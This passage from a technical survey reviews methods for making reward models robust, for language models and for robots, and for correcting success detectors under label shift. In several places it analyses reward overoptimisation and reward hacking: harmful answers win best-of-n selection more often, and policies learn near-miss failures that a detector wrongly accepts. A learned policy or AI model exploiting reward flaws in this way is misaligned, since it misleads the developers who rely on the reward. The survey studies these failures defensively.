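| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Win rate, best-of-8 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Win rate, best-of-64 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Win rate, DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% |

The policy gains are large, but length accounts for much of them. Best-of-64 answers averaged 2,992 characters with the ordinary model and 1,770 with RRM, and RRM's best-of-64 gain is 22 points with the length correction but 5 without it. ODIN, a reward model designed only to separate quality from length, reached a 48.3% win rate with DPO and achieved more than three quarters of RRM's gain. The ties contributed little, since without them the DPO win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44.

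### Rewriting one quality at a time

Borrowed responses can teach a reward model to recognize relevance, but not to tell which of two on-topic answers is more accurate. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) adds that information with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five qualities that matter for a prompt. When the prompt asked for a table of two potential causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then rewrites the winning answer to be worse on one quality, for instance by leaving out how greenhouse gases trap heat, and the losing answer to be better on one. The reward model trains on pairs that rank the original winner above its degraded version and the improved answer above the original loser.

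An answer that becomes more complete usually becomes longer too, so these pairs could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the two scores differ by $\Delta$, a tie adds

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

to the loss, which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. These ties have the same gap as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues explain that they teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, which still allows bullet points to raise the score of a relevant answer.

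They trained on about 60,000 original pairs plus the rewrites and ties that were difficult for an ordinary reward model, which brought the total to about 3.5 times the original number. One of their tests was *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which alters RewardBench in ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding typos or swapping the format of the final answer. The table gives accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, first as a model that reads both responses together and then as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

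| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.6%, 74.6% | 75.2%, 74.8% | 74.0%, 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2%, 79.1% | 82.5%, 83.5% | 87.8%, 85.5% |
| reWordBench | 60.0%, 61.5% | 64.7%, 65.7% | 72.7%, 69.8% |

Crome lost about half a point on familiar data but gained much more elsewhere. Most of its advantage over RRM on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning. RRM had a mixed effect on safety in this replication. Safety accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.7% in the model that reads both responses and rose from 69.3% to 73.1% in the Bradley–Terry model.

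In the best-of-n test, GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models had selected from the same policy's samples. With four samples per prompt, it preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%. With 32 samples, these rose to 45% and 22%. The margin grew only because there were fewer ties. Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons both times, so the wider margin doesn't show increasing robustness. Crome also won about 67% of decided comparisons against RRM, so RRM may have had little advantage over the ordinary model here.

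A test on harmful prompts showed overoptimisation with all three reward models, though less with Crome. With two samples, the selected answer was harmful in about 32% of cases under each model. With 32 samples, the rate rose to 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome.

In the ablations, Crome was least robust when trained on ranked rewrites without any ties. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties were those in which the language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content but kept the losing answer's style. Srivastava and colleagues chose the unrelated questions, partly because these rewrites did not match the winner's content perfectly.

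Crome's lead over RRM depended heavily on the rewriting model. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini, the lead shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2 on reWordBench and from 5.3 to 2.6 on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the rewriter's knowledge. That may be true, but neither baseline received any information from the rewriter. A fairer control would have Gemini label an equal number of ordinary response pairs.

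### Paraphrases as extra data or as a penalty

Wu and colleagues compared augmentation with an explicit invariance penalty on the same paraphrases. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with human ratings, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every response. Let $r$ be the score of a response, $\tilde r$ the score of its paraphrase and $s$ the human rating. The two losses are

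$$\text{augmentation: } (r-s)^2 + (\tilde r - s)^2, \qquad \text{penalty: } (r-s)^2 + 10\,(r-\tilde r)^2$$

The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on the altered ones.

| Category | Standard | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 93.0%, 80.8% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 67.5%, 54.6% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 79.8%, 72.6% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
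| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 85.2%, 67.0% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

Augmentation lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. On hard chat, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on the original pairs and rose by only 0.5 on the altered ones. Augmentation also didn't make the model more robust to paraphrasing in that category. Paraphrases reduced accuracy by 6.6 points without augmentation and 6.8 with it. On safety, accuracy fell on both the original and altered pairs. Wu and colleagues report a smaller gap between the two as better robustness, but on safety the gap shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs. They suggest that safety did not benefit because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

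The penalty cost still more on the original pairs but did better than augmentation on the altered ones. The two losses are closer than they look. If $m$ is the average of $r$ and $\tilde r$, the augmentation loss equals

$$2(m-s)^2 + \tfrac12 (r-\tilde r)^2$$

so augmentation already contains an invariance penalty. Relative to the term that fits the rating, its weight is 0.25, compared with 10 in the explicit version. The experiment therefore mostly compares a weak penalty with one 40 times stronger. Outside safety, a stronger penalty gave lower accuracy on original text and higher accuracy on altered text. A developer who wants invariance can get more of it by raising the weight, which is simpler than generating more paraphrases.

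Wu and colleagues also used the penalised model to choose among 64 responses and to fine-tune a policy on the chosen ones. The resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using the standard model. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, judged these comparisons. The test did not include the augmented model.

The methods differ in what the developer has to know in advance. The MMD penalty from the previous section requires a named, measurable feature. A paraphrase penalty instead requires a rewriter that leaves quality unchanged. The paraphrase penalty's second term contains no rating, so a developer could apply it to unlabelled responses from the current policy. RRM requires neither a feature nor a rewriter, but the borrowed responses must really be worse. Crome requires a list of the qualities that matter, but not of the irrelevant features. That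 list can be contentious. Format counts as a quality in the global-warming example, but the same paper names formatting as a typical spurious feature.

### When the rewriter changes too much

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how imperfect rewrites can distort the estimated effect of a feature on the reward. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the opening vowel had lowered it. To correct for this, they have GPT-4o rewrite the new version to restore the vowel, then compare the two rewrites. Neither had typos and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. This works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and affect the reward by the same amount whether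 or not the feature is present.

The same problem can affect training pairs. In Crome, a rewritten answer is labeled as preferred when it improves on the original and as rejected when it is worse, so the effects of any patterns the rewriter introduces should roughly cancel if the filter keeps similar numbers of each. If rewritten answers are always rejected, the reward model can learn to give lower scores to answers with those patterns.

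Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used one-sided pairs of this kind. They took pairs in which neither response had a given bias, had GPT-4o add the bias to the loser, and fine-tuned reward models to prefer the original winner. They measured how often the models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 100 test pairs per bias. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

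With 100 pairs per bias, neither rise is conclusive, but the design makes overcorrection likely. The added pairs never show a biased response winning or tying, so they train the model to penalise the feature when it should have no effect on the score. Before the correction, the models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. In the original training data, when only one answer had structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that augmentation nearly removed reward models' preferences between prefixes that mention different groups, but made the models prefer responses with no prefix.

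In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to find its own mistakes. A policy trained on the preferences writes a new answer one token at a time. At each step, the method considers only the policy's most likely tokens and favours those that the reward model scores low. If the answer scores below the original rejected answer, the method adds it to the training data as a preferred answer. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, supplies bad answers that score too high. Pathmanathan and Huang search only the 5% of pairs that the reward model already fits best, which they consider the most influential.

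They tested this on two safety datasets, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. The resulting reward models were on average more robust than RRM to padding and to harmful words that were capitalised, repeated or misspelled, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered pairs. But the labels are less certain than the originals, because an answer built from tokens the reward model scores low may really be worse. Pathmanathan and Huang used the labels without human checks because of the cost, and suggest that another round of human annotation would improve them.

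## Robot reward models across cameras, scenes and bodies

A robot's reward model usually scores camera images, which can change a lot even when the task stays the same. For example, someone may move the camera, the lighting may change, or another laboratory may use a different arm. Researchers first addressed these shifts with adversarial training and data augmentation, much as they later did for text, and more recently with very broad training data.

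The experiment that best isolates augmentation of the reward model required a robot to lift a block among irrelevant ones. Augmentation and an adversarial constraint each helped little alone, but the robot solved the task when they were combined. Robometer, a 2026 reward model trained on very broad data, ranks attempts by unfamiliar robots about as well as attempts by familiar ones, although its large dataset may not be the reason.

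### Imitating from another viewpoint

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator learns to tell an expert's states from the policy's, and the policy earns more reward when its states look more like the expert's. If the demonstrations come from a different camera, the discriminator can separate the two sets by viewpoint, and the policy can't earn more reward by changing its behavior.

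Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, used gradient reversal to deal with this. A small network extracted features from 50-by-50-pixel images. One head used a frame and the frame four steps later to predict whether the behaviour was expert. A second head predicted which environment a frame came from, and they reversed its gradient to train the network to remove information about the environment from the features. The training data included both expert and non-expert behaviour from the demonstrator's environment. With only expert behaviour from that environment, the expert and environment labels would have been identical, so removing information about the environment would also have removed the information needed to recognise expert behaviour.

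The experiments covered three simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees and the target changed colour. The arm's length also changed in the reaching task. Averaged over five runs, the policies learned reasonable behaviour on all three tasks, and the domain head was essential each time. A policy trained from the demonstrator's viewpoint and then moved to the new one without adaptation failed badly.

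With this method, the final reward on the point task fell roughly linearly as the difference between the camera angles grew. The pendulum experiment varied only the pole's colour, because changing the camera angle left too little information in the invariant features. Putting too much weight on the domain head also destroyed information the reward needed.

Training was unstable at first, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to the domain head. One cause may be the same mismatch in success rates that can affect DIAL, since an untrained policy almost never succeeds but many of the demonstrations do. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a later alternative that uses two autoencoders to separate the viewpoint from the state instead of discarding the viewpoint.

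### Discriminators that memorise the scene

A discriminator can find irrelevant differences even when the camera never moves. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay on the table. The reward was $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a frame came from the expert, so it falls from 0.69 at $D=0.5$ to 0.01 at $D=0.01$.

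The discriminator memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It could then give nearly every frame from the policy a reward close to zero, whether or not the robot had lifted anything. It also scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them. The policy did much better when Żołna and colleagues started its training episodes from block positions in the demonstrations, so that memorising them no longer helped the discriminator.

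Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the policy has done anything useful. Any difference between those frames must be irrelevant. If $G$ is the usual GAIL objective, the discriminator maximises

$$G(\text{expert}, \text{policy}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\text{early expert}, \text{early policy})$$

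The second term makes the discriminator unlearn whatever separates the early frames, and it switches off once accuracy on them falls below one half. This avoids the problem of unequal success rates, because the early frames contain no successes on either side. Matching the features of all frames, as in third-person imitation, does not avoid this problem. Żołna and colleagues tried that approach and found that it did not adequately stop the discriminator from using irrelevant details.

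Once a policy begins to succeed, its successful frames carry the label "policy", which trains the discriminator to score success low. As a second precaution, Żołna and colleagues therefore end an episode early if the discriminator's score stays above its median for ten steps.

TRAIL reached expert level on four manipulation tasks with 100 human demonstrations for each, while standard GAIL failed. It also solved block lifting when the demonstrator's gripper was a different colour from the policy's. However, the method needs frames that contain no task information, and its constraint would not cover differences that appear only later in an episode.

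### Augmenting the reward model's images

Żołna and colleagues also randomly altered the training images to keep the discriminator from overfitting. They changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise and sometimes dropped a camera. They ran both discriminators with and without these changes. The table gives the policy's best approximate true reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over seeds.

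| Task | Discriminator | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift a block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift a block among others | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift a block among others | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

This experiment nearly isolates the effect of applying augmentation to the reward model. On the harder task, augmentation alone scored 30 and the early-frame constraint alone scored 10, but the combination scored 180. One possible reason is that the constraint covers only early frames, so an unaugmented discriminator could still memorise later ones, while random changes of colour and cropping leave the positions of the other blocks visible. The test gives little evidence about performance with a new camera or room, because the policy trained and operated in the same scene.

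Domain randomisation changes the simulated scene itself. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) varied the textures of the table, floor, background and robot, the camera's position, direction and field of view, and the image noise. The images did not have to look realistic. Every object had a random texture, so the network had to recognise objects by shape and size, which suited the task of locating them. The same procedure would teach a reward model for "put the red block in the bowl" to ignore colour, even though success depends on it.

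*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a reward model for 24 simulated tasks. Training randomised the position of the camera on the gripper and drew a second view from several alternatives. The model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. But this figure uses the best camera configuration and prompt for each task, so it does not show how much a worse configuration would lower accuracy, or how much the randomisation helped.

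Recent tests of visual randomisation have mostly evaluated policies. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) randomises camera pose, lighting colour, tabletop texture and table height while collecting demonstrations. *Augmentron* (2026) augments recordings from four cameras at once and tests the resulting policies on placing a cup, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. Success in such tests would not show that the same visual changes improve a reward model.

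### Randomising the reward's inputs or the policy's

Any change to a training image or video must keep the success label correct if the data trains a reward model, and the action correct if it trains a policy. Mirroring a picture of an open drawer keeps the success label correct but reverses the sideways movement the arm should make. Mirroring a video of "push the cup from left to right" also makes the success label wrong.

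A policy also has to work in a new kitchen whenever the robot is used there, while the reward model has to work there only when the policy is being trained or evaluated. A reward model that still works in the new kitchen can therefore be used to retrain a policy that fails there.

*Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards* (Wang, Fang and Hager, 2024) tested this kind of repair. The researchers trained a policy and a reward predictor together in a plain simulated scene, then froze the predictor and kept training the policy in front of distracting video backgrounds, using only the predicted reward. The starting policy already used augmented images. Across six tasks with the hardest backgrounds, its average score rose from 371 to 530. Another method, which adapted in the new scene using a self-supervised task instead of a reward, averaged 336, so access to the new scene alone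 does not explain the gain.

More than half the improvement came from the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the score rose from 303 to 860. On the running task, the score fell from 171 to 154, probably because the predicted rewards were too inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a reward predictor may degrade less than a policy when the scene changes. First, a policy's wrong actions lead it into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. Second, the predicted reward in the new scene looked roughly like $kr+b$, a shrunken and shifted copy of the true reward $r$, and the two rewards have the same optimal policy if $k$ is positive. The second argument works when every episode has the same length. If an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, a positive $b$ adds reward at every step and can make the robot delay success. The experiment also did not vary the reward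 predictor's augmentation, so it is better evidence for using a second, frozen model than for randomising that model's inputs.

### DVD: the same task in different videos

Recorded videos can supply variety that a simulator lacks. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier, DVD, to predict whether two videos show the same task. One video might show a person closing a drawer at home and the other a robot closing a cabinet. At test time, a person films the desired task once, and the reward is the similarity between that video and the robot's behaviour.

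The human clips came from a crowdsourced collection covering 174 kinds of action. DVD used clips of at most 15 of these kinds, together with 120 robot demonstrations of each of three tasks in the main simulated experiments. Chen and colleagues balanced human and robot videos in each batch and trained only the part that compares two videos, keeping a pretrained video encoder fixed. Unlike domain-adversarial training, DVD has task labels in both domains, so it learns directly which human and robot videos show the same task.

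For the real-robot test, DVD was trained on demonstrations with a file cabinet, and the robot then worked in front of a toy kitchen. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Reward model's training data | Familiar task, new scene | New task, new scene |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 | 5 |
| Human videos only (an earlier classifier) | 4 | – |
| Robot videos only | 5 | 6 |
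| Robot videos and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot videos and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot videos and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot videos and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

Adding human videos improved success, but adding more did not always improve it further. The four rows with human videos average about 10 successes in 20 trials, compared with 5 or 6 for robot videos alone. Choosing the best row after the fact exaggerates the benefit, because the standard error is about two successes and the peak at six tasks could be chance. Simulation showed a similar pattern: average success on unseen tasks rose from 33% with robot videos to 55% with nine human tasks, then fell to 46% with twelve.

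Chen and colleagues used this reward for planning rather than to train a policy. The robot used a video-prediction model to predict the results of many action sequences, then carried out the sequence whose predicted result DVD scored highest. In the simulated scenes, the prediction model had been trained on data from the test environment, so only the reward model transferred to a new scene.

### Robometer: a million trajectories

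Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, extended the approach to about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. The sources include laboratory demonstrations, simulations, kitchen videos and many failed attempts. Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained model that reads images and text, and its loss is a sum of three equally weighted parts:

- Progress: for each frame of a successful video, predict how far through the task it is, from 0 to 1.
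- Success: predict whether the task is complete.
- Preference: given two videos and an instruction, predict which video does better.

The preference pairs need no new human labels. Some contrast a better attempt with a worse one, and others contrast the requested task with a different task. In a third kind, part of a successful video runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

Several details guard against shortcuts. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't treat length as a sign of quality. In half the pairs that contrast two tasks, both videos come from the same dataset, because otherwise the model could recognise the right video by the look of the laboratory. Liang and colleagues also checked ten trajectories from each source to find out when the robot finished the task, since operators often keep recording afterwards.

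Kendall's τ measures how well a model ranks attempts. It is 1 when the model puts every pair in the right order and 0 when it does no better than chance. On test videos from three institutions, Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.48 when trained without the reversed videos. This is another controlled result for augmentation of a reward model. Unlike changing the light or texture, reversing videos creates failures with new labels and does not teach the model to ignore anything.

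Liang and colleagues then used Robometer's reward without further training. On a Franka arm, which is well represented in the training data, it helped a pretrained policy improve from 20% to 85% success in about 45 minutes of practice. RoboReward, an earlier reward model, took the same policy to 55%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the 30-point difference is fairly convincing, though one task is a narrow basis for comparison. On a longer, two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

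### Large Reward Models

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used 24 data sources: 20 robot datasets, two datasets of people handling objects and two simulators. They trained three separate models from Qwen3-VL-8B, one to compare two frames, one to estimate progress and one to judge completion. The labels come from time alone, so a frame 70% of the way through a recording counts as 70% progress even if the robot was standing still.

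The extra training made a modest difference to accuracy. The share of progress estimates within 0.2 of the label rose from 42% to 51%, but accuracy at judging whether a task was finished stayed at 69%.

In a simulator outside the training data, PPO with the progress reward raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, and the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. With Robometer as the reward and the same settings, it reached 57.4%. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per condition and repeated only the evaluation, with standard deviations of one to three points. These differences are therefore too small to rank the reward models.

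They also checked whether policy training had made the frozen progress model less accurate. It ranked 80% of pairs correctly on the starting policy's trajectories and 93% on the trained policy's, so this short run showed no sign of overoptimisation. The trained policy's pairs may have been easier to rank, though, because it reached clear successes more often.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. They collected 60 attempts per task, used the progress scores to select and repeat the better ones, and trained the policy on those. The table gives success rates over 60 trials. "Unspecialised" means the original Qwen model with the same prompts.

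| Task | Starting policy | Unspecialised scores | Large Reward Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The specialised scores helped on every task, while the original model's scores made drawer opening much worse. Overall success was 34% for the starting policy, 48% with the original model's scores and 65% with the specialised ones. The smallest gain, 12 points on can stacking, is only about 1.3 standard errors. Wu and colleagues did not include a policy that imitated the same 60 attempts without selection, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed.

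### Robots outside the training data

Robometer's test set includes three kinds of robot that its training data lacks. The table gives Kendall's τ on each part of the test set. The middle version of Robometer was trained only on RoboReward's dataset of about 45,000 trajectories.

| Robot and laboratory | In Robometer's full data | RoboReward-4B | Robometer, 45,000 trajectories | Robometer, full data |
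|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, USC | yes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Franka, MIT | yes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| xArm, USC | yes | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Koch, USC | no | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Trossen, USC | no | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| SO-101, UT Dallas | no | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The full model averages 0.65 on the familiar robots and 0.64 on the new ones. That is good evidence that a reward model can transfer to a new body, although the tasks differ between rows and may not be equally hard.

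The last two columns show that extra data helped most clearly on the kinds of robot it contained. With more than 20 times as much data, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.65 on the familiar robots but only from 0.62 to 0.64 on the new ones, and the score fell on two of the three new robots. The paper lists between 24 and 36 trajectories for four of the six sets, so individual rows are noisy.

There is also some evidence that Robometer helps train better policies on the new robots. On the SO-101, Liang and colleagues trained policies from both good and poor demonstrations, and Robometer's rewards led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, averaged over two tasks. On the Trossen, they used Robometer to pick useful clips from unlabelled recordings. Policies fine-tuned on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies fine-tuned on clips picked by the best competing method.

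Neither Robometer nor Large Reward Models uses importance weights, a domain critic or unlabelled data from the target, so in practice broad training data has largely replaced these methods. But no one has shown that they are unnecessary, because neither paper measures the effect of adding an adaptation step to its broadly trained model. The benefit of broad data also depends on pretraining. A 500-million-parameter network trained on the same million trajectories, but without the pretrained vision-language model, scored 0.01 on the same test.

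Labels from the target domain still made a large difference. On RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections, Robometer scored 0.44 without further training and 0.79 after Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on RoboFAC data.

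## Success detectors when the policy's success rate changes

A success detector's input distribution shifts as the policy improves, even when the camera, scene and robot stay the same. If successes and failures each still look as they did in the training data, this is pure label shift, and the developer can correct for it without new labels. The correction fixes the reported success rate and the detector's confidence, but it can't improve the detector's ranking of episodes.

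Failures can look different as a policy improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a simulated robot's success rate from 67% to 97%. For one type of failure, the share that a fixed detector wrongly accepted rose from 31% to 50%. The danger is greater when the policy trains on the detector's outputs, because it can learn to produce the failures that the detector accepts.

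### One detector at three success rates

Suppose a developer trains a detector on images, half of which show successes. On held-out images, it accepts 95% of successes (the true-positive rate) and 5% of failures (the false-positive rate). The table shows what happens if these two rates stay fixed while the policy's success rate changes.

| Policy's success rate | Episodes accepted | Failures among accepted episodes | Chance of success at a score of 0.9 | Score at which success and failure are equally likely |
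|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 32% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 77% | 1.3% | 97% | 0.20 |

At a 5% success rate, 50 of 1,000 episodes succeed. The detector accepts 47.5 of them on average, along with 47.5 of the 950 failures.

The last two columns assume that the detector's scores were accurate probabilities on the balanced training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success for an image equal the overall odds of success times a ratio that measures how much more typical the image is of successes than of failures. Label shift leaves that ratio alone. If $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the success shares in the source and the target, then

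$$\text{odds}_T(x) = \text{odds}_S(x)\cdot\frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds of success are 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 19 for a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of success.

The developer can estimate $\pi_T$ from unlabelled episodes. If $t$ is the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the detector accepts a share $a = t\,\pi_T + f(1-\pi_T)$ of episodes, and therefore

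$$\pi_T = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

When the detector accepts 9.5% of episodes, the estimated success rate is 0.045/0.90, or 5%. With 200 episodes, the standard error of this estimate is 2.3 percentage points, even if the developer knows $t$ and $f$ exactly. If the detector happens to accept only 4% of episodes, the estimate is negative.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a version for any number of labels. It uses the detector's confusion matrix, which records how often each predicted label occurs together with each true label in held-out source data. Multiplying this matrix by the label weights gives the shares of predicted labels in the target. In the example,

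$$\begin{pmatrix}0.095\\0.905\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.475 & 0.025\\ 0.025 & 0.475\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{success}}\\ w_{\text{failure}}\end{pmatrix}$$

and inverting the matrix gives weights of 0.1 for successes and 1.9 for failures. The developer can retrain the detector with these weights, after setting any negative ones to zero. Because the weights depend only on the label, they are much milder than weights on whole states or responses. An original sample of 1,000 balanced labels has an effective size of 552 at a 5% success rate and 735 at 80%.

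The method works even with an inaccurate detector, as long as the matrix is invertible, but the estimates are noisier. For a detector that accepts 60% of successes and 40% of failures, Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights is about 20 times larger than for the detector in the example. They advise collecting balanced labels and correcting only after a test has detected a shift. Their experiments used images of digits and everyday objects and changed the label proportions artificially, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held.

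Graded rewards, such as progress from 0 to 1, need a weight for every value of the label. In *Learning under Target Shift*, Liu and Guo (2026) estimate these weights from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The error of their estimate shrinks at the best possible rate as data is added, but that rate can be slow. In a typical case, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples.

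### What the correction leaves unchanged

The correction multiplies every episode's odds by the same number, so it can't change how the episodes rank. If a plug that is almost in the socket scores higher than one that is fully in, it will still score higher after the correction. Retraining with label weights can reorder some episodes if the network can't fit the data exactly, but it gives the network no new information about what a near miss looks like.

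The correction changes the threshold for accepting an episode, the size of any reward based on the detector's probability, and the success rate that the developer reports. Its effect on training depends on how the policy uses the verdicts. If the reward is 1 for an accepted episode and 0 otherwise, a success earns $t = 0.95$ on average and a failure earns $f = 0.05$, whatever the success rate. Even when half the rewarded episodes are failures, a success still earns $t - f = 0.90$ more on average than a failure.

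A policy that imitates accepted episodes would copy as many failures as successes in the first round. But if the false positives are random, each round multiplies the odds of success by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The success rate would rise from 5% to 50%, then 95%, then 99.7%.

In preference pairs, the label records whether the first or the second response won. If the order is random, the first wins half the time whichever policy wrote the responses, so correcting for a change in label shares would give both labels a weight of one. The mix of pairs still changes, however. If good responses rise from 50% to 80% of the policy's output, the share of pairs with one good and one bad response falls from 50% to 32%, which leaves more comparisons between responses of similar quality.

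### Whether failures keep looking the same

The accepted share alone can't show whether the detector's error rates have changed. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20% while the policy still succeeds 5% of the time. The detector now accepts 24% of episodes, four fifths of which are failures, and the formula gives an estimated success rate of 21%. The developer would think the policy succeeds four times as often as before. The same change matters less when the policy succeeds 80% of the time, because 5% of accepted episodes would be failures and the estimate would be 83%.

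Lipton and colleagues propose a test for label shift that uses image features as well as the detector's verdicts. The developer reweights the labelled source images with the estimated label weights, then compares their average features with those of the policy's images. Under label shift, the two averages should differ only by sampling error. Harmless changes such as new lighting would also make the averages differ, and the test would miss a new kind of failure that the features don't capture.

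Guan and colleagues tested the assumption. A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray, and it often failed by holding the cube above the tray floor without letting go. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged success from a single image from a low camera in front of the tray. The policy trained only on episodes that the simulator confirmed as successes, so training did not reward it for fooling the detector. The table shows averages over 20 seeds, and its middle column is a control that refitted the policy to all its episodes, including failures.

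| Measure | No training | Refitted to all episodes | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Episodes that end with the cube held | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of these that the detector accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of these with the cube below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Accepted failures of this kind, among all episodes | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

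When the cube is below the rim, the tray's wall can hide the gap beneath it. In a separate set of staged failures, the detector accepted 148 of 160 held cubes below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training changed the mix of low and high cubes but barely changed the detector's error rate at a given height. The detector accepted 86% of low cubes before training and 90% after, and 6% of high cubes before and 5% after. The original test images for this task contained no low held cubes, and the detector had accepted none of the failures in them. That false-positive rate of zero was correct for those images but far too low for the policy.

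The total number of undetected failures still fell because the policy failed much less often. More than half of the rise in acceptance also appeared in the control that selected nothing, so learning to succeed is only part of the cause. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable numbers, and it used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube. A neural network might not link the two cases this way.

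### False positives that a policy can learn

In the imitation example, random false positives soon became unimportant. Suppose instead that the entire 5% false-positive rate comes from one near miss, such as a cube resting on the tray's edge. The detector always accepts this near miss and always rejects other failures. At first, 5% of episodes are successes and 4.75% are near misses. After one round of imitating accepted episodes, each makes up half of episodes. After two more rounds, the success rate falls to 47%, because the detector rejects a few successes but no near misses.

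The false-positive rate is now 100%, since every remaining failure is a near miss. Using the old error rates, the developer would estimate a success rate of 103% after the first round. The developer would know that 103% is wrong, but most errors of this kind would produce a plausible estimate.

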